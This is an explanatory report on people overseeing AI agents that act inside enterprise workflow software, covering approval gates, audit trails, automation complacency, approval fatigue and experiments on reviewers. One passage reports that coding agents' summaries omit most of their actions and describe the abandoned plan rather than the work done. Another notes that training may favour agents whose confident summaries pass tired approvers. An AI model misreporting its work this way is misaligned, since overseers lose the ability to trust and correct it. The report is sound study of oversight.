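# Human oversight of AI actions inside enterprise workflow software

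## How AI acts inside business software

Companies use enterprise workflow software to keep records and manage work in finance, inventory, customer relations, sales and support. AI models now work inside these programs, where they sort complaints, fill in fields, issue refunds and approve payments. The result is a changed value in a database, rather than the answer a chat assistant would give someone to read. An embedded AI action is a change of this kind that a model makes or decides as a step in a workflow. Human oversight of embedded AI actions means people's ability to notice, understand, stop and reverse them.

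*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent AI agents. Enterprise products are the largest group, with 13, followed by 12 chat applications and 5 browser agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues also point out that an agent can cause harm directly, whereas a chatbot often does so through a person who acts on what it wrote.

### The software and its automatic parts

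Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software covers finance, stock and purchasing. When a company ships an order, the ERP lowers the stock count, records what the customer owes and posts the sale to the general ledger, the master list of the company's accounts. Customer relationship management (CRM) software records who the customers are, what they have bought and what the sales staff have promised them. Ticketing software turns every request for help from a customer or employee into a ticket with an owner, a priority and a status. Salesforce, a CRM vendor, uses "case" for a stored description of a customer's feedback, problem or question. Any of these databases can be a system of record, which the company treats as authoritative on matters such as whether a customer has paid.

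Much of this software ran on automatic rules long before language models. These business rules change records whenever a condition holds. Zendesk, which makes ticketing software, calls its rules triggers. Each trigger pairs conditions with actions, such as assigning a new ticket to the finance team if its topic is billing. Whenever someone creates or updates a ticket, the software checks it against every active trigger in order, and a company may have up to 7,000. If a trigger changes the ticket, the software starts again from the first trigger, skipping any that have already fired, because the change may have made another trigger's condition true. Zendesk warns customers that the order in which triggers fire is not always easy to predict.

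Rules can also change records other than the one that set them off. On ServiceNow, a platform for IT and service requests, a rule may run before the system saves a change and block it, run right afterwards and pass the new values to related records, or run later as a separate process, according to ServiceNow's *Business rules and script includes*. ServiceNow applies these rules in the same way whether a change comes through a form, a list or a web service, so software can set them off just as an employee can. A side effect is a record change that an action causes beyond the one requested. Zendesk, by contrast, exempts what it calls AI agent tickets from its triggers.

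Business software records a name for every change, but often not the name of anyone who decided on it. Some software runs under a service account, a login that belongs to a program, while other software runs under the name of whoever triggered it. According to Salesforce's *Your Guide to Determining the Flow Running User and Its Execution Context*, most automated flows in Salesforce record the current user as the person who made the change. A flow triggered by a change to a record also ignores that user's limits on which records she may open or edit, so an employee's name can appear on a change that the system would have refused to let her make by hand. A contributor to *Run as System property in Flow designer*, a thread on ServiceNow's user forum, describes the opposite problem, in which a flow that runs as the system leaves only the word "system" on the record, which is awkward when an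 auditor asks who changed it.

An approval gate is a point where the workflow waits for a person to accept or reject an action. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) treats it as a distinct component of a program's design, where execution pauses for permission, clarification or other input. For administrators, the gate is a setting, such as the "supervised" mode described in ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, which stops an individual tool from running until someone approves. Whoever chooses that setting decides, perhaps months ahead, whether anyone will review a given action, such as a refund.

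### Three places for a model

In its most limited role, a model suggests something that a person then acts on. Salesforce's *Turn on Einstein Classification Apps* describes a model that learns from a company's closed cases to predict field values in new ones. On the lowest setting, the model lists the three most likely values for a field. On the next setting, the form opens with the best value already filled in, and the employee must confirm it and save.

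On the highest setting, the model controls one fixed step of the flow. If its confidence exceeds a threshold the administrator sets with a slider, the software saves the value without review, then runs any routing and assignment rules the company has attached. ServiceNow's *Create a model to predict record fields* describes a similar choice for each field: fill it in, recommend a value, store the prediction for monitoring only, or switch prediction off.

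An administrator can turn the model's suggestions into automatic decisions by changing a setting, without changing the model. To help administrators choose, Salesforce provides a chart of how often the top recommendation matched the field's value when the case closed. But where the form already shows the model's best guess, employees who save it without checking raise the match rate, and a high match rate is the argument for removing employees from the step.

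An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing and running software operations until it judges the task done. Each operation it requests, such as "update ticket" or "issue refund", is a tool call. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model directs its own steps, from workflows, in which code written beforehand fixes the path. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent takes in an observation, retrieves what is relevant from memory, proposes an action, submits the proposal to a check and executes the action if it passes. The check is the natural place for an approval gate. Execution changes both the environment and the memory, and the next observation comes from that changed state, so the agent bases later steps partly on the results of earlier mistakes.

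An administrator can list in advance every value that a classifier might put in a "topic" field. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that nobody can list all the sequences of tool calls that an agent might produce. Testing before release therefore cannot cover them all. Many products combine the two kinds of automation. Staufer and colleagues found that enterprise agents are typically workflow builders in which the agent acts inside individual steps.

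### A refund, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a customer writes to a mail-order kitchen equipment company to complain that it charged her card $84 twice. The company's ticketing software has a classifier like the one described in Zendesk's *Automatically classifying tickets with intelligent triage*. It reads the ticket's subject and first public message and fills in the topic, sentiment and language, each with a confidence value. The classified ticket then goes to an AI agent that has its own service account and permission to refund up to $200 without approval.

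| Step | What enters the records | Name on the change | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The complaint arrives | A new ticket with the customer's message | The customer | Anyone watching the support queue |
| 2. The model classifies it | Topic "duplicate charge", sentiment "negative", confidence values; a trigger then assigns the ticket to the agent | The ticketing software | A support employee who opens the ticket, though no one has a reason to |
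| 3. The agent issues the refund | An $84 refund in the ERP, with matching ledger entries | The agent's service account | Accounts staff when they next reconcile payments; the customer when the money arrives |
| 4. A business rule reacts to the refund | The customer's status in the CRM changes to "billing review", which stops her from paying by invoice | The agent's service account or "system", depending on the product | A salesperson who opens her record |
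| 5. The agent closes the ticket | Status "solved"; a trigger emails the customer | The agent's service account | The customer, who reads the email; a manager, who sees one more closed ticket in a weekly total |

The agent makes three tool calls to find the customer, list her payments and issue the refund. It finds two payments of $84 on the same day and judges the second to be a duplicate. Suppose, though, that she had ordered the same saucepan twice, once as a gift, and had forgotten. The refund is then wrong, but the ERP still accepts it, the rule still fires and the ticket still closes. This is a silent failure, meaning a wrong or missing action that produces no error message and looks like success. Even a correct refund can do harm through the rule in step 4. The customer discovers weeks later that she can no longer pay by invoice, and nothing at the checkout links this to her complaint.

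The names in the third column depend on configuration. When an employee asks an agent for something, Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, logs the agent as "By User" and the employee as "On Behalf Of User". When a schedule or an event starts the agent, the log shows only the agent's account, according to Workday's *Agent Security*. The $84 refund would be logged this way because no employee asked for it. By default, a ServiceNow agent has the permissions of whoever starts it. A company can instead give the agent a permanent identity with wider permissions, which lets a user with few privileges trigger actions she could not perform herself. In the example, the customer's email led to a payment from the ERP, which she has no access to.

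If an employee had asked a chat assistant about the complaint, he would have read the answer, and no money would have moved until he acted. Even if he read carelessly, he would have had the question, the answer and the power to act in front of him together. Embedded actions separate these. ServiceNow describes agents with automated triggers as operating "without a conversational user", and in the refund example each person involved sees only part of what happened. The customer sees an email and a credit on her card. The process owner, the manager responsible for refunds, sees totals. The administrator who maintains the software can look up the rule and the log entries but does not know whether the company owed anyone $84.

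### Four forms of oversight

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, about how they oversee coding agents. The developers set controls beforehand, planned jointly with the agent, watched it in real time and reviewed the result. In business software, an approval gate replaces joint planning, because an agent that starts work when an email arrives has nobody to plan with. Oversight in business software takes four forms: limits fixed in advance, approval before an action, monitoring during it, and review and reversal afterwards.

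Limits need little attention once they are in place. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* advises administrators to confine each agent to defined topics and actions and to grant it only the permissions its tasks require. The $200 ceiling in the example is one such limit. But a limit may apply to only one component. ServiceNow cautions that the access lists in its agent-building tool control who may start an agent, not what the agent can access once it runs. According to ServiceNow's *Flow roles*, a flow uses the roles configured for it, which override the agent's. ServiceNow's business rules also bypass access controls unless a developer makes them apply those controls. So even if the mail-order company forbade its agent to change customer status, a flow or business rule could still change it.

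Requiring a person's approval before an action suits actions that can't be reversed. Xu proposes treating actions according to their impact and reversibility, so read-only queries may run with little deliberation, while payments need extra verification or a person's confirmation. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating enterprise agents, adds dual approval for some actions and a class of actions that companies should never delegate to an agent. Such schemes rest on separation of duties, an old accounting principle that no one person or program may both start and approve the same transaction.

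An approver can judge only the information she is shown. If a prompt reads "Refund $84, duplicate charge", she can't tell that the customer ordered two saucepans unless she also sees the list of orders. People who approve many prompts in a row also stop paying close attention to them, a problem that Mitchell and colleagues discuss as approval fatigue.

Monitoring an action as it happens works best when the action is slow. The refund agent's three tool calls might take a few seconds, and Mitchell and colleagues observe that agents in general produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. A manager can realistically watch only total refunds, with an alarm that suspends the agent's account if refunds in any hour pass a set number. The alarm would catch an agent that issues far too many refunds, but it would miss a single mistaken one.

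Reviewers can later consult the audit log, which is the system's record of who or what changed which field, and the agent trace, which records the agent's tool calls, their results and the text it wrote along the way. Reversing an action can be hard because restoring a field does not undo what followed from the change. To take back the mistaken refund, the company must charge the card again and explain the error to the customer. The "billing review" status may still remain, because cancelling a refund does not reverse a rule that ran when the refund posted. An employee has to know that the rule exists and correct the status separately.

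### When oversight is meaningful

Mitchell and colleagues define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does, and they stress that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. They argue that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but offer little on whether anyone can realistically do it at each decision. A working definition has to include that practical question. Oversight of an embedded AI action is meaningful when a person can notice the action, understand it well enough to judge it, and intervene in time to prevent or repair the harm, and has the authority to intervene. Laws set their own tests in different words.

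The mail-order company fails this test, although its employees between them meet every part of it. A support employee could notice the refund by opening the ticket, but may have no right to reverse it. An accountant sees it after the money has gone and has no reason to doubt it. The administrator can suspend the agent at once but cannot tell a good refund from a bad one. The manager has authority over the whole process but sees only a total. A company can divide the four powers among several people, provided that whoever notices a problem can explain it to someone with authority in time to stop it. For the $84 refund, that time runs from the agent's third tool call until the money leaves the company's account, unless an approval gate holds the refund for longer.

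## Why supervising reliable automation is hard

Suppose the mail-order company now holds every refund its agent prepares until an employee approves it. The reviewer sees a queue of refunds, each with a customer's name, an amount and a reason such as "duplicate charge", and clicks "approve" or "reject". She has the authority to stop a wrong refund, but almost all of them are correct. Decades before language models existed, researchers studied similar jobs in process plants and cockpits and found that people are poor at checking a machine that rarely fails.

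### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes plants where a computer controls the equipment. Bainbridge argued that designers automate such plants because they regard operators as unreliable, yet they leave operators every task they could not automate. Operators are left to watch the automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong. The irony is that more may depend on operators as the controls improve, even as they get less practice.

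Operators lose knowledge of a process when they stop running it themselves. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported that some people feared the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. In the refund queue, a reviewer who spent years handling complaints knows that two identical payments on one day are sometimes for two gifts. Her successor, who has only approved the agent's proposals, has had no chance to learn this.

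Operators also lose track of what the process is doing. When they run it by hand, they keep in mind the predictions and decisions they have made about its current state, which Bainbridge calls working storage. This takes time to build up, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Anyone who has to take over suddenly lacks it. Later researchers called this the out-of-the-loop problem. Mitchell and colleagues write that people who move from doing a task to watching it lose situation awareness, their perception and understanding of what is going on around them.

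An employee who handles a complaint herself reads the message, opens the list of orders and finds the two saucepans along the way. A reviewer gets only the agent's conclusion. To judge it properly, she has to rebuild the case, and if she does this for every case, the agent saves little labour and may even add some. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too.

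According to vigilance studies that Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

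Not all of this applies to office work. A refund can wait at an approval gate, so the reviewer doesn't need to react quickly. Bainbridge thought that people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers, so a reviewer with few cases and plenty of time might do well. The reviewer also acts on every record, whereas a plant operator may watch a steady dial for hours. But a reviewer can click "approve" all day without taking in what she approves, just as an operator can keep the log without taking in the readings. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but the mistaken $84 refund looks exactly like a correct one.

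### Divided attention

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, usually because it has mostly been right. Automation bias means following an automated suggestion even when other available information contradicts it. Researchers had usually treated the two separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and explained them with one model based on attention.

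Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. If someone who reviews an AI agent's refunds also answers the phone, a caller she keeps waiting will complain, whereas a refund she approves unread will almost certainly be fine. It is therefore reasonable, at least at first, for her to move her attention to the phone. When nothing bad follows, she checks a little less the next day, a process they call "learned carelessness". Unreported errors make this worse, because a customer who receives $84 too much has little reason to report it, and the reviewer comes to believe the agent is more reliable than it is.

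Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because no alert appeared, and errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. For example, a reviewer might have the order list open, showing that the customer bought two saucepans, and still approve a refund because the summary says "duplicate charge". She may have looked at the list without taking it in, or relied on the summary instead of looking.

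Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify, which suggests that carelessness is not simply a fault of character. Taking away a reviewer's phone would probably improve checking more than telling her to concentrate. The theory predicts which way attention will drift, but experiments are needed to measure how many errors people miss as a result.

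### What an approval button lacks

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what a person needs in order to reduce the risks of an AI system by overseeing it. They propose four conditions, all of them necessary:

- **Causal power:** she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would avert it.
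- **Self-control:** she can choose any of the available courses of action and carry it through, which requires her to stay attentive.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests their due weight.

Sterz and colleagues hold that someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. They therefore define effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. All four conditions come in degrees, and they leave open how much is enough in a given setting, so the definition is more useful for identifying a weak approval gate than for certifying a good one.

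The approval button does best on causal power, provided that "reject" stops the payment. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person influence the system. The button would be a pseudo-option if the software automatically approved any refund left waiting for four hours, or if the agent could resubmit a rejected refund under a new number. Even a working button may not let the reviewer undo a change that a business rule later makes to the customer's status.

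Epistemic access is harder to provide. The reviewer needs the list of orders and some idea of which rules the refund will trigger. People who see the agent's conclusion first notice mainly the information that agrees with it. One remedy is to let the reviewer form her own judgment before she sees the agent's recommendation. Sterz and colleagues note that forcing people to think about a case first partly counters the effect but makes them like the system less.

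Reviewing a dull queue undermines an overseer's self-control. Sterz and colleagues count oversight as ineffective if the job is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander, however conscientious the employee is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accordingly connects self-control to stimulating work and to the overseer's autonomy.

The company can also unintentionally give the reviewer an incentive to approve, for example by paying her by the number of tickets closed or by requiring a written explanation for rejections but not for approvals. Sterz and colleagues make a similar point about overseers who must file a report whenever they override a system.

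Weakening one condition for oversight may weaken another. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people overseeing a drone that crashed felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, when they had no meaningful choice. These self-reports may not match how well people oversee, but they suggest that an approval button that gives an employee no real choice can discourage her from trying to understand what she approves.

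### More approvals than attention

Approval fatigue is the inattention that sets in after many prompts in a row. Unlike complacency, which comes from a system's good record and the demands of other work, it can result from the number of requests even when the agent is unreliable. Luo and Leon-Garcia warn that review gets worse when requests come too often or leave too little time.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Gradient Institute for Australia's industry department, describes an organisation-level problem called oversight saturation, in which the volume of agent activity overwhelms reviewers' attention, so they over-trust the system and rubber-stamp its requests. This can happen long before any error gets through. The report's main remedy is to set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and, when the queue exceeds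 it, to slow the work down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that substantive review requires V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs needing review in a period, L is the minutes needed to check each one properly, and C is the minutes reviewers have available. According to *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), when decisions far exceed people's capacity to verify them, approval continues only as a formality based on proxy signals. In a refund queue, a confident summary could be such a signal.

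In a hypothetical example, a large retailer's agent prepares 2,000 refunds a day, and 40 of them (2%) are wrong. The retailer can have its staff glance at all 2,000, or study only the 200 that software flags as suspicious.

| | Check every refund | Check flagged refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds checked | 2,000 | 200 |
| Time per refund | 30 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Total time | 16.7 hours | 6.7 hours |
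| Wrong refunds among those checked | 40 | 24 |
| Share of these that reviewers detect | 50% | 80% |
| Wrong refunds caught | 20 | about 19 |
| Wrong refunds missed, out of 40 | 20 | about 21 |

Checking only the flagged refunds takes 40% of the time and misses about one more error. The retailer could spend the ten hours saved on quick checks of 1,200 of the unflagged refunds, which would catch about five more errors and leave 15 or 16 missed.

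This result depends on the flag, which gathers 60% of the errors into a tenth of the refunds. If the software picked 200 refunds at random, they would contain about four errors, and staff would catch three. However carefully staff check the flagged refunds, they will miss the 16 errors outside them. An agent's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much checking it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a measurement in which two AI systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability.

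The table is based on the assumptions that reviewers detect errors at the same rate all day, that all errors are equally costly, and that staff never reject a correct refund. The theory gives good reason to doubt the first assumption. If staff wrongly rejected just 1% of the 1,960 correct refunds, about 20 customers a day would wait for money the retailer owed them, as many as the number of errors caught.

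Managers can't easily notice a fall in the detection rate. If V is the number of actions, p the error rate and d the share of errors that reviewers detect, *Flow-by-Flow* gives the undetected errors as Vp(1−d) and the detected ones as Vpd. Managers see only the detected ones. If tired reviewers at the retailer went from catching half the errors to catching a quarter, the daily count of known errors would drop from 20 to 10, and the agent would appear to have improved.

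### Does the work wear down the overseer?

In an August 2026 position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewers get worse at the job over time, as well as tiring during a shift. Good oversight takes critical judgement, situation awareness and knowledge of the work. These weaken in reviewers because extended use of AI gives them fewer chances to practise.

Reviewer fatigue can also affect how agents are trained. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may use it in training. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which are harder to scrutinise.

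The evidence for the decline is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues rely on older research on automation, software developers' accounts of their own waning attention, and studies of people who used AI for tasks such as writing essays. Nobody in the essay studies was approving another party's actions. A refund reviewer could plausibly lose skill in the same way, for the reasons Bainbridge gave, but how much and how soon are unknown.

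One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for her to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to catch up. Their reply is more convincing for general-purpose agents than for a refund queue, where the task may stay the same for months. A reviewer there could learn the agent's typical mistakes, as long as someone tells her which ones she missed.

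Mitchell and colleagues expect better explanations and richer logs to help but not to solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong and can anchor people's judgement, and no interface prevents fatigue in a long session. They also argue that better-aligned agents will still need oversight, because training on people's preferences can't replace it when the people giving the feedback are the same tired overseers. A simpler reason to keep oversight in business software is that even a perfectly aligned agent will act wrongly on an out-of-date record.

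Their remedies include having reviewers record their own decision first, rotating them between tasks, and giving them some cases to handle without AI. Like Reid and colleagues, they also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. Still, planting errors is one of the few ways to estimate d directly, though it may make reviewers seem more vigilant than they normally are. If the retailer planted 40 wrong refunds a day among the 40 real ones, staff would see errors twice as often and would probably look harder. The software would also have to intercept each planted refund before any money was paid out.

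### False assurance

Rules that require human oversight may do harm if that oversight so often fails. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that a person keep discretion over the outcome, and some require that oversight be "meaningful". Green argues that most of the evidence shows people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. They defer to bad advice from algorithms and override good advice. For instance, judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and so detained more people.

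Green further concludes that officials feel safe adopting a flawed algorithm because a person is nominally in charge, and that when it does harm, the blame falls on the front-line employee instead of the people who chose the system. If an algorithm is safe only when people override it often, he says, its owners should improve it or stop using it. He notes that much of his analysis also applies outside government. A retailer's directors might approve a refund agent because "a person signs off every payment", and later hold that person responsible for 20 errors a day, though she had only 30 seconds to find each one.

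The best reply to Green's critique accepts most of the evidence but draws a narrower conclusion. Green defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a decision, so his critique applies to approval gates but not to spending limits, alarms on totals or later review. The evidence also varies. Green cites a child-welfare screening tool whose errors staff often overrode, and Sterz and colleagues cite other cases where operators caught a system's mistakes. They also describe a method in which a model acts alone only when it can narrow the options to one, and otherwise gives a person a short list. On some tasks, people chose more accurately from the short list.

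How well people can supervise automation also depends on whether they can check the answer. A judge using a risk score has to predict what a defendant will do, which nobody can look up. But a refund reviewer can check the order list to see whether a customer ordered two saucepans, so results from the courtroom may understate how well she can do.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, agrees with Green that overseers are fallible and proposes designing institutions to account for this. He distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can change a decision as it is made, from second-degree overseers, who audit and correct decisions afterwards. At the retailer, the reviewer at the gate would be a first-degree overseer, and a colleague who samples approved refunds would be second-degree.

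This reply works only for a company that finds out whether its oversight catches errors. Green similarly says that agencies should show evidence for any proposed form of oversight before adopting an algorithm. He also wants the public to review that evidence, a step with no obvious counterpart inside a private firm. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) warns that a system could satisfy a checklist without much reduction in risk, so a checklist is no substitute for such evidence.

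### How many records to sample

The colleague who samples approved refunds needs to know how many to draw. If a fraction p of them are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one error is 1−(1−p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing an error, she needs 149 refunds if 2% are wrong and 2,995 if 0.1% are wrong. At two minutes each, checking them takes about 5 hours in the first case and 100 in the second. The larger sample also exceeds a day's refunds, so she would have to collect it over at least two days.

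Better agents are harder to check by sampling, an irony of the kind Bainbridge described. If a colleague checks 149 refunds and finds no errors, she has good evidence that the error rate is below 2%. But she has learned almost nothing about whether it is as high as 0.1%, because at that rate a sample of 149 would contain an error only 14% of the time. If she does find a wrong refund, any other wrong refunds remain in the accounts until someone looks for them.

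The formula holds for a random sample from a very large pool in which errors occur independently and at a steady rate, but errors in business software may well come in clusters. A faulty rule could produce 40 wrong refunds in one hour and none for the rest of the week, and a sample from any other day would miss them all.

The calculation also assumes that the colleague recognises every error in her sample. If she recognises only half of them, the effective error rate is p/2, and the required samples grow to 299 and 5,990 records. Checking more records won't help her find a mistake that she can't recognise from what is on her screen.

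## Experiments on people who check automated work

A company can't count the incorrect refunds its reviewers miss, so researchers give people automated work that contains known mistakes and count how many they overlook. The classic experiments used flight simulators, and more recent ones test people who supervise AI agents.

### Steady automation and divided attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people do three jobs at once on a simulated flight display. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the method. The 24 participants steered a target with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while software monitored four gauges for faults. The software corrected most faults, and participants had ten seconds to spot each one it missed and press a key. They knew the software was not completely reliable, but the researchers had told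 them to focus on the two manual tasks.

Every ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For some participants, the software caught the same number in each block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9. After the fourth block, participants whose software alternated caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those whose software was constant kept missing many more, and they did no better when it missed seven faults per block than when it missed two. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, this group improved but did not catch up.

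Parasuraman and colleagues also tested people who had no manual tasks. These people caught the faults that the software missed very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. In this setting, complacency occurred only when the automation was steady and people had competing work, as the attention theory predicts. Both conditions apply to a refund reviewer who also answers the phone. But anyone who looked at the gauges could see a fault, which is not true of a mistaken refund.

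*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Dell'Acqua, reports an experiment closer to office work. He hired 181 freelance recruiters to read 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview. He asked them to judge only mathematical ability, because he had each applicant's score from an international test of adult skills. He randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or an AI whose recommendations were right about 75%, about 85% or all of the time. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback, and the other 32 counted.

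Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate spent longer on each application than those whose AI was 85% accurate, and followed its recommendations less often. They also scored higher on a ten-point measure that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Dell'Acqua concludes that a better AI can lead to worse joint decisions because people stop making an effort. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how often their interview decisions were right.

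Dell'Acqua explains the effect with a model in which a recruiter can either follow the AI or check, at a cost C, and learn the right answer. If a right decision is worth 1, checking is worthwhile only when the AI's chance of being wrong is greater than C. People always check a useless AI and never need to check a perfect one, so the errors occur when the AI's quality is in between. The model assumes that checking reveals the right answer, but a recruiter who has to guess a maths score from a CV can't be sure of it.

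Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from the paper's results that recruiters were right about 72% of the time without AI, 75% with the weaker AI and 74% with the better one. The better AI alone was right 85% of the time, so recruiters using it would have scored 11 points higher by accepting every recommendation. Their main fault was overriding good advice, which makes "asleep" an odd description of them. Collins also notes that recruiters read that one AI had performed "very well" and the other "well". He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

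If an experiment counts only the errors people catch, and not the correct work they reject, someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

### What the reviewer sees

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake in a task much like work at an approval gate. Eighty volunteers each had to approve or deny 12 actions that an agent proposed while handling email, shared documents and purchasing. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some supplier invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The tool and the recipient are allowed, but the file contains raw invoice rows that the agent copied into it several steps earlier.

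Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| Display | Approvals of forbidden actions | Approvals of permitted actions | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

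Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last two displays differ only in how they arrange the facts, and the evidence that the arrangement helped is weak. After adjustment, the approval rate for forbidden actions was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last display than with the one before it, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden actions with each display.

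Suppose reviewers at the large retailer, with its 2,000 refunds a day, performed at these rates. Moving from the short description to the last display would stop about 12 more of the 40 wrong refunds but block about 114 more of the 1,960 correct ones. These figures only illustrate the trade-off, because the drop in approvals of permitted actions comes from seven decisions out of 120, and people probably reject more readily when half of all requests are bad than when almost none are.

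More information also gives people more to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. They checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and lists its steps in a trace with screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the standard trace. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the participants and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches and ten of twelve price comparisons for aquarium passes. In six of the price comparisons, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the trace that the agent had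 added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart held only two. A refund reviewer could make the same mistake by reading the agent's trace without checking the ERP.

Next, the researchers tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants identified wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The checklist took longest, at almost nine minutes per task, compared with six and a half for the others.

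For the final study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace, so that clicking a requirement or assumption led to the relevant step. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the standard trace and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

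When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 271 seconds with the standard trace and 230 with the new display (effect size g = −0.65). If such times follow a bell curve, the average time with the new display would be shorter than about 74% of times with the standard trace. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgements out of 48 (g = 0.18). The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display and 3.6 with the standard trace (g = 0.85).

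With only 12 participants, these estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the time saving runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so there may have been no saving. The interval for accuracy, from −0.52 to 0.94, is consistent with anything from a moderate decline to a large improvement. The interval for the rise in confidence, from 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero.

The misplaced confidence may have arisen because the new display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's trace recorded as complete, even when the trace was wrong. Hossain and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the facts from a separate record of the agent's tool calls. In business software, an approval screen could likewise show payment records from the ERP next to the agent's reason for a refund.

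Agents' summaries also leave a lot out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of the agents' actions in thousands of real work sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. The further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work it did. Many of the missing actions may have been trivial, such as opening a file, but a reader of the report can't tell which ones were.

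### Busy, confident and wrong

People can also check a lot without checking the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a silent defect but passed the automatic tests that participants had to run. In the other two, it had a visible defect, failed those tests and came with a comment pointing out the problem. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

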